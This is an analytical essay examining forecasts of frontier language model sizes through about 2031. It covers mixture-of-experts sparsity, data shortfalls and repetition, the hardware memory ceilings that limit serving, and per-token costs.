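The ratios of 20 and 40 apply to dense models. For mixtures of experts, Nesov relies on *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mostly at Apple, trained models at five compute budgets between 3 × 10^19 and 10^21 FLOPs. At each budget they varied the total size of the model and the share of experts left idle for each token, from 0 to 98%. As that share rose, the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones, and its error fell at every budget.

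A sparse model with few active parameters does less arithmetic per token, so the same compute can train it on more text. Experts that are idle for one token still improve the model, because other tokens use them. Nesov estimates from the paper's plots that at 8x sparsity, the best number of tokens per active parameter is about three times that of a dense model, and the sparse model performs as well as a dense one trained with three times the compute. At 30x sparsity, the estimate for both factors is about six. Multiplying Llama 3's ratio of 40 by these factors gives 120 tokens per active parameter at 8x sparsity and 240 at 30x.

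Suppose a developer switches from a dense model to one with 30x sparsity and keeps the compute the same. The ratio of training tokens to active parameters grows sixfold, so active parameters fall by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, and training tokens rise by the same factor. Total parameters grow about 12-fold. The new model is better and costs less to run per input token, but it needs 2.4 times as much training text and far more memory.

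*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same directions of change in its own runs, so the general pattern looks solid. The figures of 120 and 240 are much less certain. The largest budget Abnar and colleagues tried was a hundred million times smaller than 10^29 FLOPs. They also found that the best active count falls faster with sparsity at larger budgets, which suggests that 240 could be too low. The formula they fitted to their results explained 99% of the variation among the models used in the fit, but only 68% among models with 98% of experts idle, which they had left out.

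Abnar and colleagues also define sparsity differently from Nesov. They counted idle experts, while Nesov divides total parameters by active ones, which include the attention tables that every token uses. Kimi K3, for example, is 56x sparse by the count of experts but 27x by parameters. Looking up "30x" on a plot based on expert counts therefore probably understates how much data a model like K3 needs.

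Sparsity may also weaken some abilities that prediction error doesn't measure. Abnar and colleagues found that among models with the same error, the sparser ones did worse at reading comprehension, perhaps because they do less arithmetic per token. The researchers suggest that longer written reasoning could compensate. In a small experiment, one mixture-of-experts model gained more from extra reasoning than they would have expected of a dense model with as many active parameters.

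### When the data runs out

At 240 tokens per active parameter, the best model for 10^29 FLOPs would have 8.3 trillion active parameters and train on 2,000 trillion tokens. Nesov assumes that a leading developer has up to 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. The data shortfall, the tokens needed divided by the unique tokens available, would then be tenfold. The 200 trillion figure is generous compared with the datasets developers have disclosed: 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, according to *Slowdown After 2028*. Common Crawl, the largest public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before filtering.

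A developer in this position could keep the model at 8.3 trillion active parameters and train on the data ten times, or train on the data once and use the same compute for a model with 83 trillion active parameters. Nesov splits the shortfall equally, increasing both the model size and the number of passes by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The model then has 26 trillion active parameters and trains for 3.2 passes.

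This changes how size depends on compute. Without a data limit, the best size and the best amount of data both grow as C^(1/2). Once the data runs out, the shortfall also grows as C^(1/2), and its square root, by which the rule enlarges the model, grows as C^(1/4). The size then grows as C^(1/2) × C^(1/4) = C^(3/4). With ten times the compute, the model gets 5.6 times larger instead of 3.2 times. (This is nearly Kaplan's exponent of 0.73, for an unrelated reason.)

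Applying the rule to Nesov's compute path gives these sizes, which match his own estimates to within rounding. He assumes 8x sparsity for 2027 and 30x from 2028, when he expects systems to have enough memory for the larger number of total parameters.

| Year | Compute (FLOPs) | Best active size with unlimited data | Tokens needed | Shortfall | Passes | Active parameters | Total parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
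| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 350 trillion | 1.7x | 1.3 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 3.7 trillion | 900 trillion | 4.5x | 2.1 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10^28 | 7.5 trillion | 1,800 trillion | 9x | 3.0 | 22 trillion | 670 trillion |
| 2030 | 10^29 | 8.3 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 10x | 3.2 | 26 trillion | 790 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 12 trillion | 3,000 trillion | 15x | 3.9 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

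The 2031 model would be large mainly because its developer had more compute than text. The data shortage would make it almost four times larger than it would be with enough text. It would be trained on only 16 tokens per active parameter, including repetitions, when the ideal would be 240.

The rule also shows which assumptions matter. With U for the number of unique tokens, the size works out to

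N = (C/6)^(3/4) / (r^(1/4) × U^(1/2))

If the best ratio r is half of what Nesov supposes, the model grows by only 19%, while having four times as much unique data shrinks it by half. Compute affects the model's size most. The whole equation depends on the equal split, which is the weakest part of the argument.

### What 100 trillion active parameters would take

For a model of a given size, the same rule gives the number of passes as the cube root of rN/U. With 100 trillion active parameters, 30x sparsity and 200 trillion unique tokens, rN/U is 240 × 100 / 200, or 120, and its cube root is 4.9. The compute is then

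6 × (100 × 10^12) × 4.9 × (200 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^29 FLOPs

With unlimited data, a compute-optimal model with 100 trillion parameters would be trained on 24,000 trillion tokens and take about 1.4 × 10^31 FLOPs, 24 times as much compute as when data is limited. A shortage of data would therefore make a model of this size possible sooner, but the model would be much worse than one trained on the full 24,000 trillion tokens.

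Changing one assumption at a time gives a sense of how firm the estimate is.

| Assumption | Passes over the data | Compute (FLOPs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30x sparsity, 200 trillion unique tokens, equal split | 4.9 | 5.9 × 10^29 |
| 8x sparsity | 3.9 | 4.7 × 10^29 |
| 100 trillion unique tokens | 6.2 | 3.7 × 10^29 |
| 1,000 trillion unique tokens | 2.9 | 1.7 × 10^30 |
| Best ratio four times higher (960) | 7.8 | 9.4 × 10^29 |
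| No repetition of the 200 trillion tokens | 1 | 1.2 × 10^29 |
| Unlimited unique data | 1 | 1.4 × 10^31 |

Nesov's path ends in 2031 at 2.2 × 10^29 FLOPs. The central figure, 6 × 10^29, is about 2.7 times larger. If compute kept growing at the rate of the path's last year, the largest run would reach the central figure in late 2032. If growth slowed to the 1.4x a year that Nesov expects once budgets stop growing, the largest run would reach it in 2034. At that slower rate, there would not be enough compute to train a 100-trillion-parameter model with unlimited data until the 2040s.

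A determined company could get there sooner if, in 2031, it ran the same chips for eight months instead of three or put about 30 of its 40 GW into a three-month run. Both are physically possible, but the longer run carries the competitive risk that has kept runs short, and the larger one would take chips away from paying customers.

Faster growth in training compute would also allow larger models. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* expected a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOPs to be feasible by 2030, which under the same rule gives about 44 trillion active parameters. If compute continued its historical fourfold annual growth from Grok 4, the largest run would pass 6 × 10^29 FLOPs near the end of 2030. The usual methods support no earlier date for a model with 100 trillion active parameters, and manufacturing and financing limits make that growth unlikely. A forecast of 100 trillion parameters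 in 2028 is much easier to defend if it means total parameters, since Nesov's model for that year has 240 trillion.

The route in the table that uses the least compute, at 1.2 × 10^29 FLOPs, falls between Nesov's runs for 2030 and 2031. The model would be trained on each token once, with only two tokens per active parameter, about the same ratio as GPT-3. Whether anyone should train such a model depends on how harmful repeating data is compared with making the model too large.

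### Whether to repeat data or enlarge the model

Nesov offers the equal split tentatively, saying that a May 2026 paper vaguely suggests it. He probably means the one by Lovelace and colleagues. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters on between 50 million and 6 billion unique tokens, for as many as 16 passes. After enough passes a model begins to memorize its training text, and its error on new text rises. The researchers found that each additional pass did more damage than the one before, and that large models on small datasets suffered most. The simplest version of their formula adds a penalty to the error:

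P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant and R is the number of passes after the first. The penalty makes repetition worthwhile at first, but beyond some level of compute the developer does better to enlarge the model and cut the passes.

They tested this by training the models that different formulas favored. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, the Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, led to 700 million parameters and ten passes. Theirs led to 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 20.4. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.)

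Their published constants can be used to check Nesov's rule against their formula. The table starts with the best model size that their fit gives without a data limit, then splits the shortfall equally.

| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Lovelace and colleagues | Equal split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 million | 10^19 | 0.7 billion parameters, 5 passes | 1.2 billion, 2.8 passes |
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 0.7 billion, 5 passes | 1.0 billion, 3.4 passes |
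| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | 2.2 billion, 3 passes | 2.1 billion, 3.2 passes |
| 500 million | 3 × 10^19 | 5 billion, 2 passes | 2.8 billion, 3.5 passes |
| 250 million | 10^19 | 3 billion, 2 passes | 1.7 billion, 4.0 passes |

The rows are ordered by shortfall, from about 8x to about 16x. The equal split gives too large a model at the top and too small a model at the bottom, but its error is always less than a factor of two, which is quite good for a rule of thumb. If the pattern held at larger scale, the best model for a 15x shortfall like that of 2031 would be larger than Nesov projects.

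Stronger weight decay, by contrast, favors a smaller model trained for more passes over the data. Weight decay is a setting that shrinks parameters slightly at each step and discourages memorization. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it to ten times the standard value, the penalty fell by about 70%, and repetition became more useful. With 500 million tokens and 3 × 10^19 FLOPs, the best model then had 2.5 billion parameters and trained for four passes, close to the equal split. It reached a perplexity of 16.6, better than the 18.2 of the 5-billion-parameter model trained with standard weight decay.

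None of these constants can be carried over to 2030. The most accurate version of the formula, which has four fitted constants, describes the experiments well but breaks down long before the scale of the forecast, as the researchers warn it may. For a model with 100 trillion active parameters trained on five passes over 200 trillion tokens, it gives a penalty of about 13. That is higher than the total error of a model that guessed at random among the 32,000 tokens in the researchers' vocabulary, which would be 10.4.

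The standard result on repetition, from Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, is that text stays nearly as valuable as new text for about four passes and then loses value, as *q0* (2026) summarizes it. Nesov's estimates through 2031 stay within that limit, and the 100-trillion model slightly exceeds it. Muennighoff's team also concluded that developers short of data should prefer more passes to more parameters, and a survey, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), still gives that advice. Lovelace and colleagues traced the conclusion to the constants in the basic error formula, which Muennighoff's team had borrowed from DeepMind's experiments. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to Muennighoff's own runs, the advice reversed.

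*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite result from Lovelace and colleagues. In its formula, the best model size for a fixed dataset levels off as compute grows and can eventually shrink. If that held for frontier models, a company with 200 trillion tokens might never have reason to train a model with 100 trillion active parameters, however much compute it had.

A developer could also spend the extra compute on training several models instead of one. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repetition, strong regularization and larger models with ensembling, in which several models are trained independently and their predictions averaged. On 200 million tokens, with unlimited compute, the combination could match the baseline with 5.17 times less data. A single model eight times smaller than the ensemble, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.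 The experiments were tiny, but a fivefold gain in data efficiency would cover half of the 2030 shortfall without deploying a larger model.

A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* raised a different doubt, which small experiments can't settle. A dataset of 40 trillion tokens contains many explanations of the same ideas in different words, so a second pass may teach a model less than it would with a small dataset. Nesov replied that ordinary scaling laws already reflect this redundancy, which is partly why progress takes exponentially more data. The reply accounts for redundancy in new text, but it doesn't show that four passes would still work well at 200 trillion tokens.

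Given these conflicts, the equal split is a reasonable but very uncertain middle estimate. For 2030, the estimates range from 8 trillion active parameters with no enlargement to 83 trillion with no repetition.

### Whether the best ratio stays the same

Nesov holds the ratio at 240 tokens per parameter from 2028 to 2031, though it may rise with compute. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models and proposed Farseer, a more flexible formula for predicting a model's error, in which the value of extra data depends on model size. They fitted it to small runs and used it to predict the error of six larger or longer ones, including a model with 25 billion parameters. Its predictions were off by 0.50% on average, against 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula. According to Farseer, 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only at around 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPs, and the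 optimal ratio rises steadily above that.

One reader of Nesov's forecast urged him to use Farseer for this reason. Nesov objected that its experiments stopped at about 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, and that he would rather assume a stable ratio than follow a complicated formula so far beyond its data. The reader then examined the published runs and found that the Chinchilla formula explained more than 99% of the variation in them, but that its errors followed a clear pattern, with misses at both ends of the range. The Chinchilla formula is therefore probably missing a real effect, although this doesn't prove that Farseer's nine fitted constants describe that effect correctly.

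Llama 3's results also suggest that the ratio rises with compute, but slowly. If Meta's trend continued, the best ratio for a dense model would grow from 41 tokens per parameter at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs to between 65 and 75 at 10^29. Multiplying by six for 30x sparsity gives 400 to 450, and the 2030 model would then have about 23 trillion active parameters instead of 26 trillion. Even at a ratio of 960, it would have almost 19 trillion. Under the equal split, a higher ratio has less effect on model size because it also increases the shortfall, which makes the model larger again.

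The constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to single-pass runs imply instead that the ratio of tokens to parameters should fall, because model size grows as C^0.59, faster than data. Extended to 10^29 FLOPs, they give an optimal dense model with more than 300 trillion parameters, trained on only about 50 trillion tokens. This result is almost certainly an artifact of small models, since Meta's experiments went to much larger budgets and found data growing slightly faster than size. Choosing the wrong constants could thus easily lead someone to predict a 100-trillion-parameter model for 2030.

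### More data, or less compute for pretraining

Images, video and machine-written text could greatly increase the supply of tokens. Epoch AI estimates the 2030 supply of text, images, audio and video at 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. With 1,000 trillion tokens, the 2030 model would have 12 trillion active parameters. With more than 3,000 trillion, no model through 2031 would be short of data. Models would then be smaller and better, and a 100-trillion-parameter model would be further off. Outsiders can't rule out a supply that large, because the leading companies don't publish the size of their datasets, which may include large amounts of video and of code from their own users.

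But a token of video may not improve a language model as much as a token of text. Another reader of *Slowdown After 2028* cited an argument by Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta: a video frame contains far more detail than a word, most of it unpredictable, so learning by prediction works less well on video. Machine-written text is worth adding only if it helps more than repeating the best human text. Nesov points to a test in which Muennighoff's team kept the half of a dataset that most resembled Wikipedia, repeated it twice, and got a better model than one trained once on the whole dataset. Adding poor data to avoid repetition can therefore do more harm than the repetition would. The forecast depends on how many tokens would help more than another pass over the good ones, and 200 trillion is a guess at that number.

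Reinforcement learning takes compute away from pretraining. Because size grows as C^(3/4), a developer that diverts half of a pretraining budget to later training ends up with a model about 40% smaller. In 2030, the model would have 16 trillion active parameters instead of 26 trillion, and if only a tenth of the 10^29 FLOPs went into pretraining, it would have fewer than 5 trillion. In reinforcement learning, too, a model that is too large can make few attempts with the available compute, and one that is too small learns little from each attempt, so there should be a best size for the two stages together. Nesov noted that, as of late 2025, researchers were still working on making reinforcement learning stable at large scale and had not published a measurement of that best size.

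## Why a model can be trainable before it is affordable to serve

A company that has trained a model still has to serve it, meaning run it for customers at a speed and cost they will accept. Serving makes different demands on hardware than training does. Developers have sometimes been able to train a model a year or more before they had enough of the right machines to serve it.

### Training tolerates slow links, but writing does not

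The text for pretraining already exists, so chips can work on millions of tokens at once. A developer gives different parts of the text to many groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model, and the groups pool their parameter updates after each step. Because no user is waiting for a particular token, the chips can work on one batch of data while another travels between machines. This lets a developer add compute by connecting more machines over fairly slow links.

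A model generates output tokens one at a time, so every delay between chips slows its output. In a mixture-of-experts model, the chosen experts usually sit on different chips, so the chips exchange data twice in nearly every layer, once to send the token to its experts and once to collect the results. These exchanges are fast enough only inside a scale-up system, a group of chips linked so closely that they work almost as one machine. In 2024 that usually meant a server with eight chips. Nvidia's current design, a rack called Oberon, links 72. Nvidia says each chip in the Rubin version can exchange 3.6 terabytes per second with the others.

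Memory also affects the cost. Reading the parameters takes as long for one request as for a hundred, so serving many together spreads the expense across them. But every request needs room for its own KV cache. If the parameters fill most of the memory, few requests fit beside them, and each customer pays for a larger share of the reading. *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an extreme case, a Groq chip with very fast but very small memory. It generates tokens quickly, but the parameters leave little room for the KV cache, so it can't serve large numbers of tokens economically on its own.

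### How reading time limits a model's size

Nesov used these facts to estimate the largest model each generation of hardware could serve at a reasonable speed. He assumed that customers want 80 tokens per second, and that the provider guesses upcoming tokens well enough to get three from each pass through the model. The system then has to complete about 27 passes per second, which leaves 37.5 milliseconds for each.

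Let T be the time a chip needs to read all its memory once. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads up to 22 terabytes per second, so T is 13 milliseconds. For a GB200, the first Blackwell chip sold in 72-chip racks, T is 24 milliseconds. If the model fits in one scale-up system, the chips read their shares of it at the same time, so a pass takes no longer than T.

A provider can divide a larger model by layers among several systems and pass each request along the chain, but then the reading times add up. Suppose the parameters take half the memory and KV caches the other half. Each of N systems spends T/2 reading its parameters. It also reads the KV caches of the requests it is currently handling, which are only one in N of those it stores, since the rest are elsewhere in the chain. Over the whole chain that comes to another T/2. A pass therefore takes

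(N + 1) × T/2

With GB200 racks, a chain of two takes 36 milliseconds and a chain of three takes 48, so two is the limit. The later GB300 has 50% more memory but reads it no faster, so T rises to 36 milliseconds and a single rack uses nearly the whole allowance. The largest model that can be served at this speed is therefore smaller on GB300 racks than on GB200 racks.

A parameter stored in four bits takes half a byte, and parameters take up half the memory, so every terabyte in the chain has room for a trillion parameters. The table gives the resulting ceilings. Nesov assumes companies have enough of a system for wide use about a year after its launch. The last column gives his own rounded estimates of the total parameters his compute path would support, assuming 8x sparsity through 2027 and 30x afterwards.

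| Year | Scale-up system | Memory | T | Longest chain | Ceiling, total parameters | Model that compute supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | H100 server | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| 2024 | H200 server | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| 2025 | GB200 rack | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion | 7.2 trillion |
| 2026 | GB300 rack | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion | 10 trillion |
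| 2027 | Rubin rack | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | Rubin Ultra, Kyber rack | 110 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 442 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | Feynman, 8 Kyber racks | 590 TB | 16 ms | 3 | 1,700 trillion | 650 trillion |
| 2030 | Second-year Feynman, 8 Kyber racks | 740 TB | 14 ms | 4 | 2,900 trillion | 790 trillion |

These ceilings are optimistic for the speed they assume because they ignore the time spent on arithmetic and on moving data between chips. Nesov expects a model at the ceiling to manage about 60 tokens per second. Three tokens per pass is also generous, as Patel and colleagues put the usual figure at 1.5 to 2. At two tokens per pass, each pass has to finish in 25 milliseconds, so the longest chain from Rubin onwards is two systems instead of three or four. The 2028 ceiling would then fall to about 220 trillion, slightly less than the size of the model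 planned for that year. A provider could instead keep the longer chain and generate text a third more slowly. Storing parameters in eight bits would halve every ceiling.

### The models of 2024 and GPT-4.5

On these estimates, serving hardware limited model size most in 2024. A developer with 32,000 H100 chips could do about 2 × 10^26 FLOPs in three months, enough to train a compute-optimal model with 530 billion active parameters and 4.2 trillion in total. The servers of the time could hold a model little more than a quarter of that size at the target speed. Developers had to train smaller models than their compute allowed, or accept models that were slow and expensive to serve. Nesov thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-4o.

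GPT-4.5 looks like an example of the second. OpenAI released it in February 2025, when few companies had Blackwell racks. Its size is unknown, but Nesov guesses that OpenAI used about 6 × 10^26 FLOPs, which would suit 900 billion active parameters and 7.2 trillion in total. At four bits each, the parameters would take up 3.6 terabytes, which one GB200 rack could hold easily. With eight-chip B200 servers, the provider would need a chain of five, a pass would take 68 milliseconds, and the model would write at most 44 tokens per second. With H100 servers, it would need a chain of 12, and the model would write about 24 tokens per second. At that speed, a model that reasons for 20,000 tokens before answering takes 14 minutes, compared with four minutes at 80 tokens per second.

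OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 30 times its price for GPT-4o. In April 2025 it announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers, and it did so in July. It recommended that they switch to GPT-4.1, which was faster and far cheaper.

Slow generation also hinders reinforcement learning, because the model has to write many long attempts. Nesov argued in late 2025 that this was why OpenAI had not done serious reinforcement learning on GPT-4.5, and he expected a properly trained version once there were enough Blackwell racks. It never came, and he says he doesn't know why. The memory shortage explains GPT-4.5's price and speed well enough, but not why OpenAI moved on from the model after the shortage eased. Better methods may have made it obsolete, or something may have gone wrong in pretraining, as a rumor had it.

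Google and Anthropic were less constrained by memory than OpenAI in 2025. Google's Trillium system had about 8 terabytes and Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra about 6, against roughly 1 terabyte in the Nvidia servers that OpenAI mostly relied on. That would have let Google and Anthropic serve models with several trillion parameters to all their users while OpenAI waited for racks with more memory.

### Why deployment takes a year or more

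Nvidia launched the GB200 rack in 2024, but by Nesov's account companies finished building gigawatt-scale sites full of them only in 2026. His ceiling of 27 trillion for 2025 therefore applied only to companies that needed few racks. Manufacturers and builders deliver racks and data centers gradually over one or two years, so the first fifth of the machines is ready long before the rest. A company can use those early racks for reinforcement learning on its next model, but they are too few to serve it to hundreds of millions of people. A company with fewer users, such as xAI, can switch to a larger model sooner.

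Customers also have to prepare their sites. In 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that land and power for data centers need planning two to three years ahead, according to Data Center Dynamics. He gave that as his reason for showing the Rubin Ultra rack so early. The rack was to draw 600 kilowatts, about four times as much as a Blackwell rack.

The largest cloud companies brought Rubin racks into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell racks took, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). Rubin uses the same Oberon rack design as Blackwell, which probably helped. But that month only covers getting delivered racks working, and a company that needs gigawatts of them still has to wait for the racks to be made and the data centers to be built. Nvidia announced on November 17, 2026 that Rubin racks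 had shipped, so wide deployment in 2027 looks on schedule, as does the 83-trillion ceiling that comes with it.

### Why compute becomes the tighter limit in 2028

Memory should still constrain model design slightly in 2027. The model in the table has 30 trillion total parameters and fits easily, but only because Nesov assumes 8x sparsity. At 30x sparsity, the same compute would produce a better model with 3.2 trillion active parameters and 96 trillion in total, too many to fit in a chain of four Rubin racks.

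In 2028 the ceiling rises to 442 trillion, while compute supports only 240 trillion even at 30x sparsity. The ceiling rises mainly because of a new rack, Kyber, which links 144 Rubin Ultra chips. Nesov expects each chip to have more than twice the memory of a Rubin chip, and the rack to have over five times as much as today's. Since the chips would also read their memory faster, T stays at 13 milliseconds and a chain can still include four racks. For Feynman, Nvidia plans to join eight Kyber racks with optical links into one scale-up system, which would multiply the memory by five again. Compute also grows about fivefold between 2028 and 2030, but the largest model it supports only a little more than triples. In 2030 the ceiling would be nearly four times the largest model anyone could afford to train.

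Nesov also concludes from this that developers will probably use most of the memory they can. Extra experts add little to the cost of a token until the model outgrows the hardware. One reader doubted this, pointing out that some newer Chinese models, such as MiniMax M2, are smaller than the ones they replaced. These examples are a good reason not to assume that every company will use most of its available memory, though a company can sell small models and still build a very large one.

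### The uncertain hardware of 2028 and later

The specifications for Rubin Ultra are less settled. When Nvidia announced its Kyber rack in 2025, it listed 1 terabyte of memory per chip and a reading speed of 4,600 terabytes per second for the whole rack. At those figures, T would be about 31 milliseconds, only one rack could be used at the target speed, and the ceiling would be 144 trillion. Nesov assumes smaller memory that is nearly twice as fast. He has some reason to, because the memory in the first Rubin chips runs well above the industry standard, and Samsung and SK Hynix have been working on faster versions. But the 442 trillion figure depends on memory that wasn't yet on sale when he made the estimate.

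Nvidia's product names are confusing. Nvidia once described Kyber as connecting 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs, counting each of the four pieces of silicon in a chip as a GPU. It now counts each chip as one GPU, so the same rack has 144. "NVL576" originally meant one Kyber rack and now means eight Oberon racks joined together.

Kyber may also be late. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had delayed it by more than a year, to 2028, because one circuit board was too hard to manufacture (The Next Web, *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*). The board connects the trays of chips to the trays of switches. It has 78 layers, and without it the rack would need more than 20,000 cables (龙, *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*). Nvidia had a fallback, two Oberon racks placed back to back, but dropped it after cloud companies objected to the awkward design. SemiAnalysis expected the eight-rack NVL576 to be late too,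 or to appear only in small numbers. That would leave Nvidia with no proven way to link more Rubin Ultra chips than an Oberon rack holds (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*).

Nvidia denied the report. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* (Tu, 2026) reports that suppliers in Taiwan also thought a delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that "our roadmap is on track", and Kerravala gives 2027 for Rubin Ultra and 2028 for Feynman. Kyber, the rack that matters for the largest models, could still be late even if Rubin Ultra arrives on time, because Nvidia also planned to sell the chip in Oberon racks.

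SemiAnalysis also claimed that Nvidia had canceled the four-die version of Rubin Ultra and kept one with two dies and about half the performance. If the smaller chip also has half the memory, a chain of four Oberon racks could serve a model with about 110 trillion parameters in 2028. That is a quarter of Nesov's ceiling, and the planned model with 240 trillion parameters would not fit.

The developer would still have a decent alternative in 8x sparsity. Under the rule that splits the data shortfall equally, the same compute would then support 9.4 trillion active parameters and 75 trillion in total, which fits. The lower sparsity would make each input token about a fifth more expensive and, by Nesov's reading of Abnar and colleagues, reduce effective compute by up to half. If Feynman slipped by a year as well, a developer could make the same compromise in 2029, with about 210 trillion total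 parameters on four of the smaller Kyber racks. Memory would then remain the tighter limit until 2030, two years longer than Nesov expects.

The Feynman forecast is the most speculative part. Nvidia has published few details, and Nesov infers its memory from industry plans. The ceilings from 2029 on also require optical links good enough for eight racks to act as one system. Patel and colleagues expect these links to arrive in volume with Feynman but call that part of the roadmap "highly likely to shift." If Feynman chips came only in single Kyber racks, the ceiling in 2030 would be about 370 trillion, less than half of what the planned model needs.

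### Ways around the ceiling

One reader of Nesov's forecasts objected that DeepSeek already serves models across many scale-up systems. The smallest unit that generates text for its V3 model uses 320 chips in 40 servers, with about 25 terabytes of memory. The model's experts are spread across all the chips, so each chip reads little from memory, and the reading times don't add up as they would if the chips worked one after another.

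DeepSeek used many servers to handle more requests at once, not to fit the model, since V3's 671 billion parameters would take up less than 3% of that memory in eight bits. Still, the example shows that a model's experts can work together across ordinary network links. Nesov replies that the delays grow with the number of layers. A model with 93 layers, like Kimi K3, needs about 186 exchanges per pass. To finish in 37.5 milliseconds, each exchange could take at most about 0.2 milliseconds on average, even if the chips spent no time on anything else. He also doubts that a developer would accept much slower service to go beyond 30x sparsity, where adding experts helps less. He calls his ceilings soft, and the DeepSeek example supports treating them that way.

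Google's chips are a stronger challenge, at least to the early ceilings. Its Ironwood chips, which Anthropic also uses, come in groups of 256 with about 50 terabytes of memory per group. By Google's figures for memory size and speed, T is about 26 milliseconds, so one group could serve about 50 trillion parameters in 2026, twice as many as Nvidia's racks. Google can also join up to 9,216 chips, with enough memory for over 1,700 trillion parameters. But each chip connects directly to only a few neighbors, so data for a distant chip has to pass through others, and exchanges among experts slow down as the group grows.

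Google and Anthropic may therefore not have to wait for Kyber. So far, the extra memory widens their choice of sparsity more than their choice of model size. The compute available in 2026 supports a model with about 28 trillion total parameters at 30x sparsity. That model would fit in an Ironwood group, but a chain of Blackwell racks could not serve it at Nesov's target speed. SemiAnalysis thought that if Kyber were late, Google's or AMD's next chips could link more memory than Rubin Ultra.

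Some chips avoid slow reading by keeping the parameters in SRAM, a much faster kind of memory on the chip itself. Nvidia paid Groq $20 billion to license its SRAM designs and hire most of its team. The new Groq chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM, and a rack holds 256 chips. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 10,000 chips, or 40 racks, but would fill only a quarter of the memory in a single GB300 rack. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, but its third-generation chip has only 44 gigabytes of SRAM, so the same model would need more than 110 wafers. A model with 240 trillion parameters would need about 2,700.

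So capacity is a worse problem for these chips than for Nvidia's racks. They could still help a very large model indirectly. Patel and colleagues describe running only the small model that guesses ahead on Groq chips, while the main model checks the guesses on ordinary chips. This would speed up the guessing, but the main model would still have to read its parameters on every pass.

### Serving 100 trillion active parameters

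With 30x sparsity, a model with 100 trillion active parameters would have 3 quadrillion parameters in total, just above the last ceiling of 2.9 quadrillion. At four bits each, they would take up 1,500 terabytes, or 51% of the memory in four second-year Feynman systems. One copy would occupy 32 Kyber racks, with 4,608 chips in total. At Nesov's estimate of power per chip, it would draw about 41 megawatts, so a gigawatt data center could run 24 copies. The model could generate up to 85 tokens per second if each pass produced three tokens, and about 57 if it produced two.

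Without the optical links, the same racks would form a chain of 32 separate systems instead of four. Reading the parameters would take more than 220 milliseconds per pass, and the model would generate about 13 tokens per second at best. That speed would be usable for overnight work but painfully slow for long reasoning or reinforcement learning.

Training compute is still the more distant requirement. Pretraining estimates have the largest run reaching the necessary 6 × 10^29 FLOPs between late 2032 and 2034, at least two years after the second-year Feynman systems are due to be in wide use. The racks could therefore arrive two years late without delaying the model. If the optical links failed altogether, the developer could use 8x sparsity instead, reducing the total to 800 trillion parameters. A chain of nine single racks could then generate about 45 tokens per second, roughly the best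 speed that GPT-4.5 could have reached on B200 servers.

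## What a token would cost on the largest models

A provider's cost per token is the chip time the token takes, multiplied by the price of that time. Input tokens mostly use arithmetic and output tokens mostly use memory reading, so their costs need separate calculations. Nesov estimates that the largest model of 2031 will have 37 times as many active parameters as the largest of 2026. An input token would cost the provider about 16 times as much, and an output token about five times as much.

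### Input tokens

At two operations per active parameter, the cost of a million input tokens on a model with N active parameters is

2 × N × 10^6 / (peak chip speed × utilization) × price of chip time

Nesov guesses that Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion active parameters, so a million tokens would take 2.6 × 10^18 operations. A GB300 chip running at 60% of its peak of 5 × 10^15 operations per second would do that in 0.24 hours, which would cost $0.79 at $3.30 an hour.

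The formula leaves out attention, which takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) counts four operations per earlier token for each number in every layer's attention heads, if the attention is conventional. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers and 128 heads of 128 numbers each, which makes 8.3 million operations per earlier token. Its parameters take 810 billion operations per new token, however long the text is. At 98,000 earlier tokens, attention takes as much arithmetic as the parameters, and at half a million it takes five times as much.

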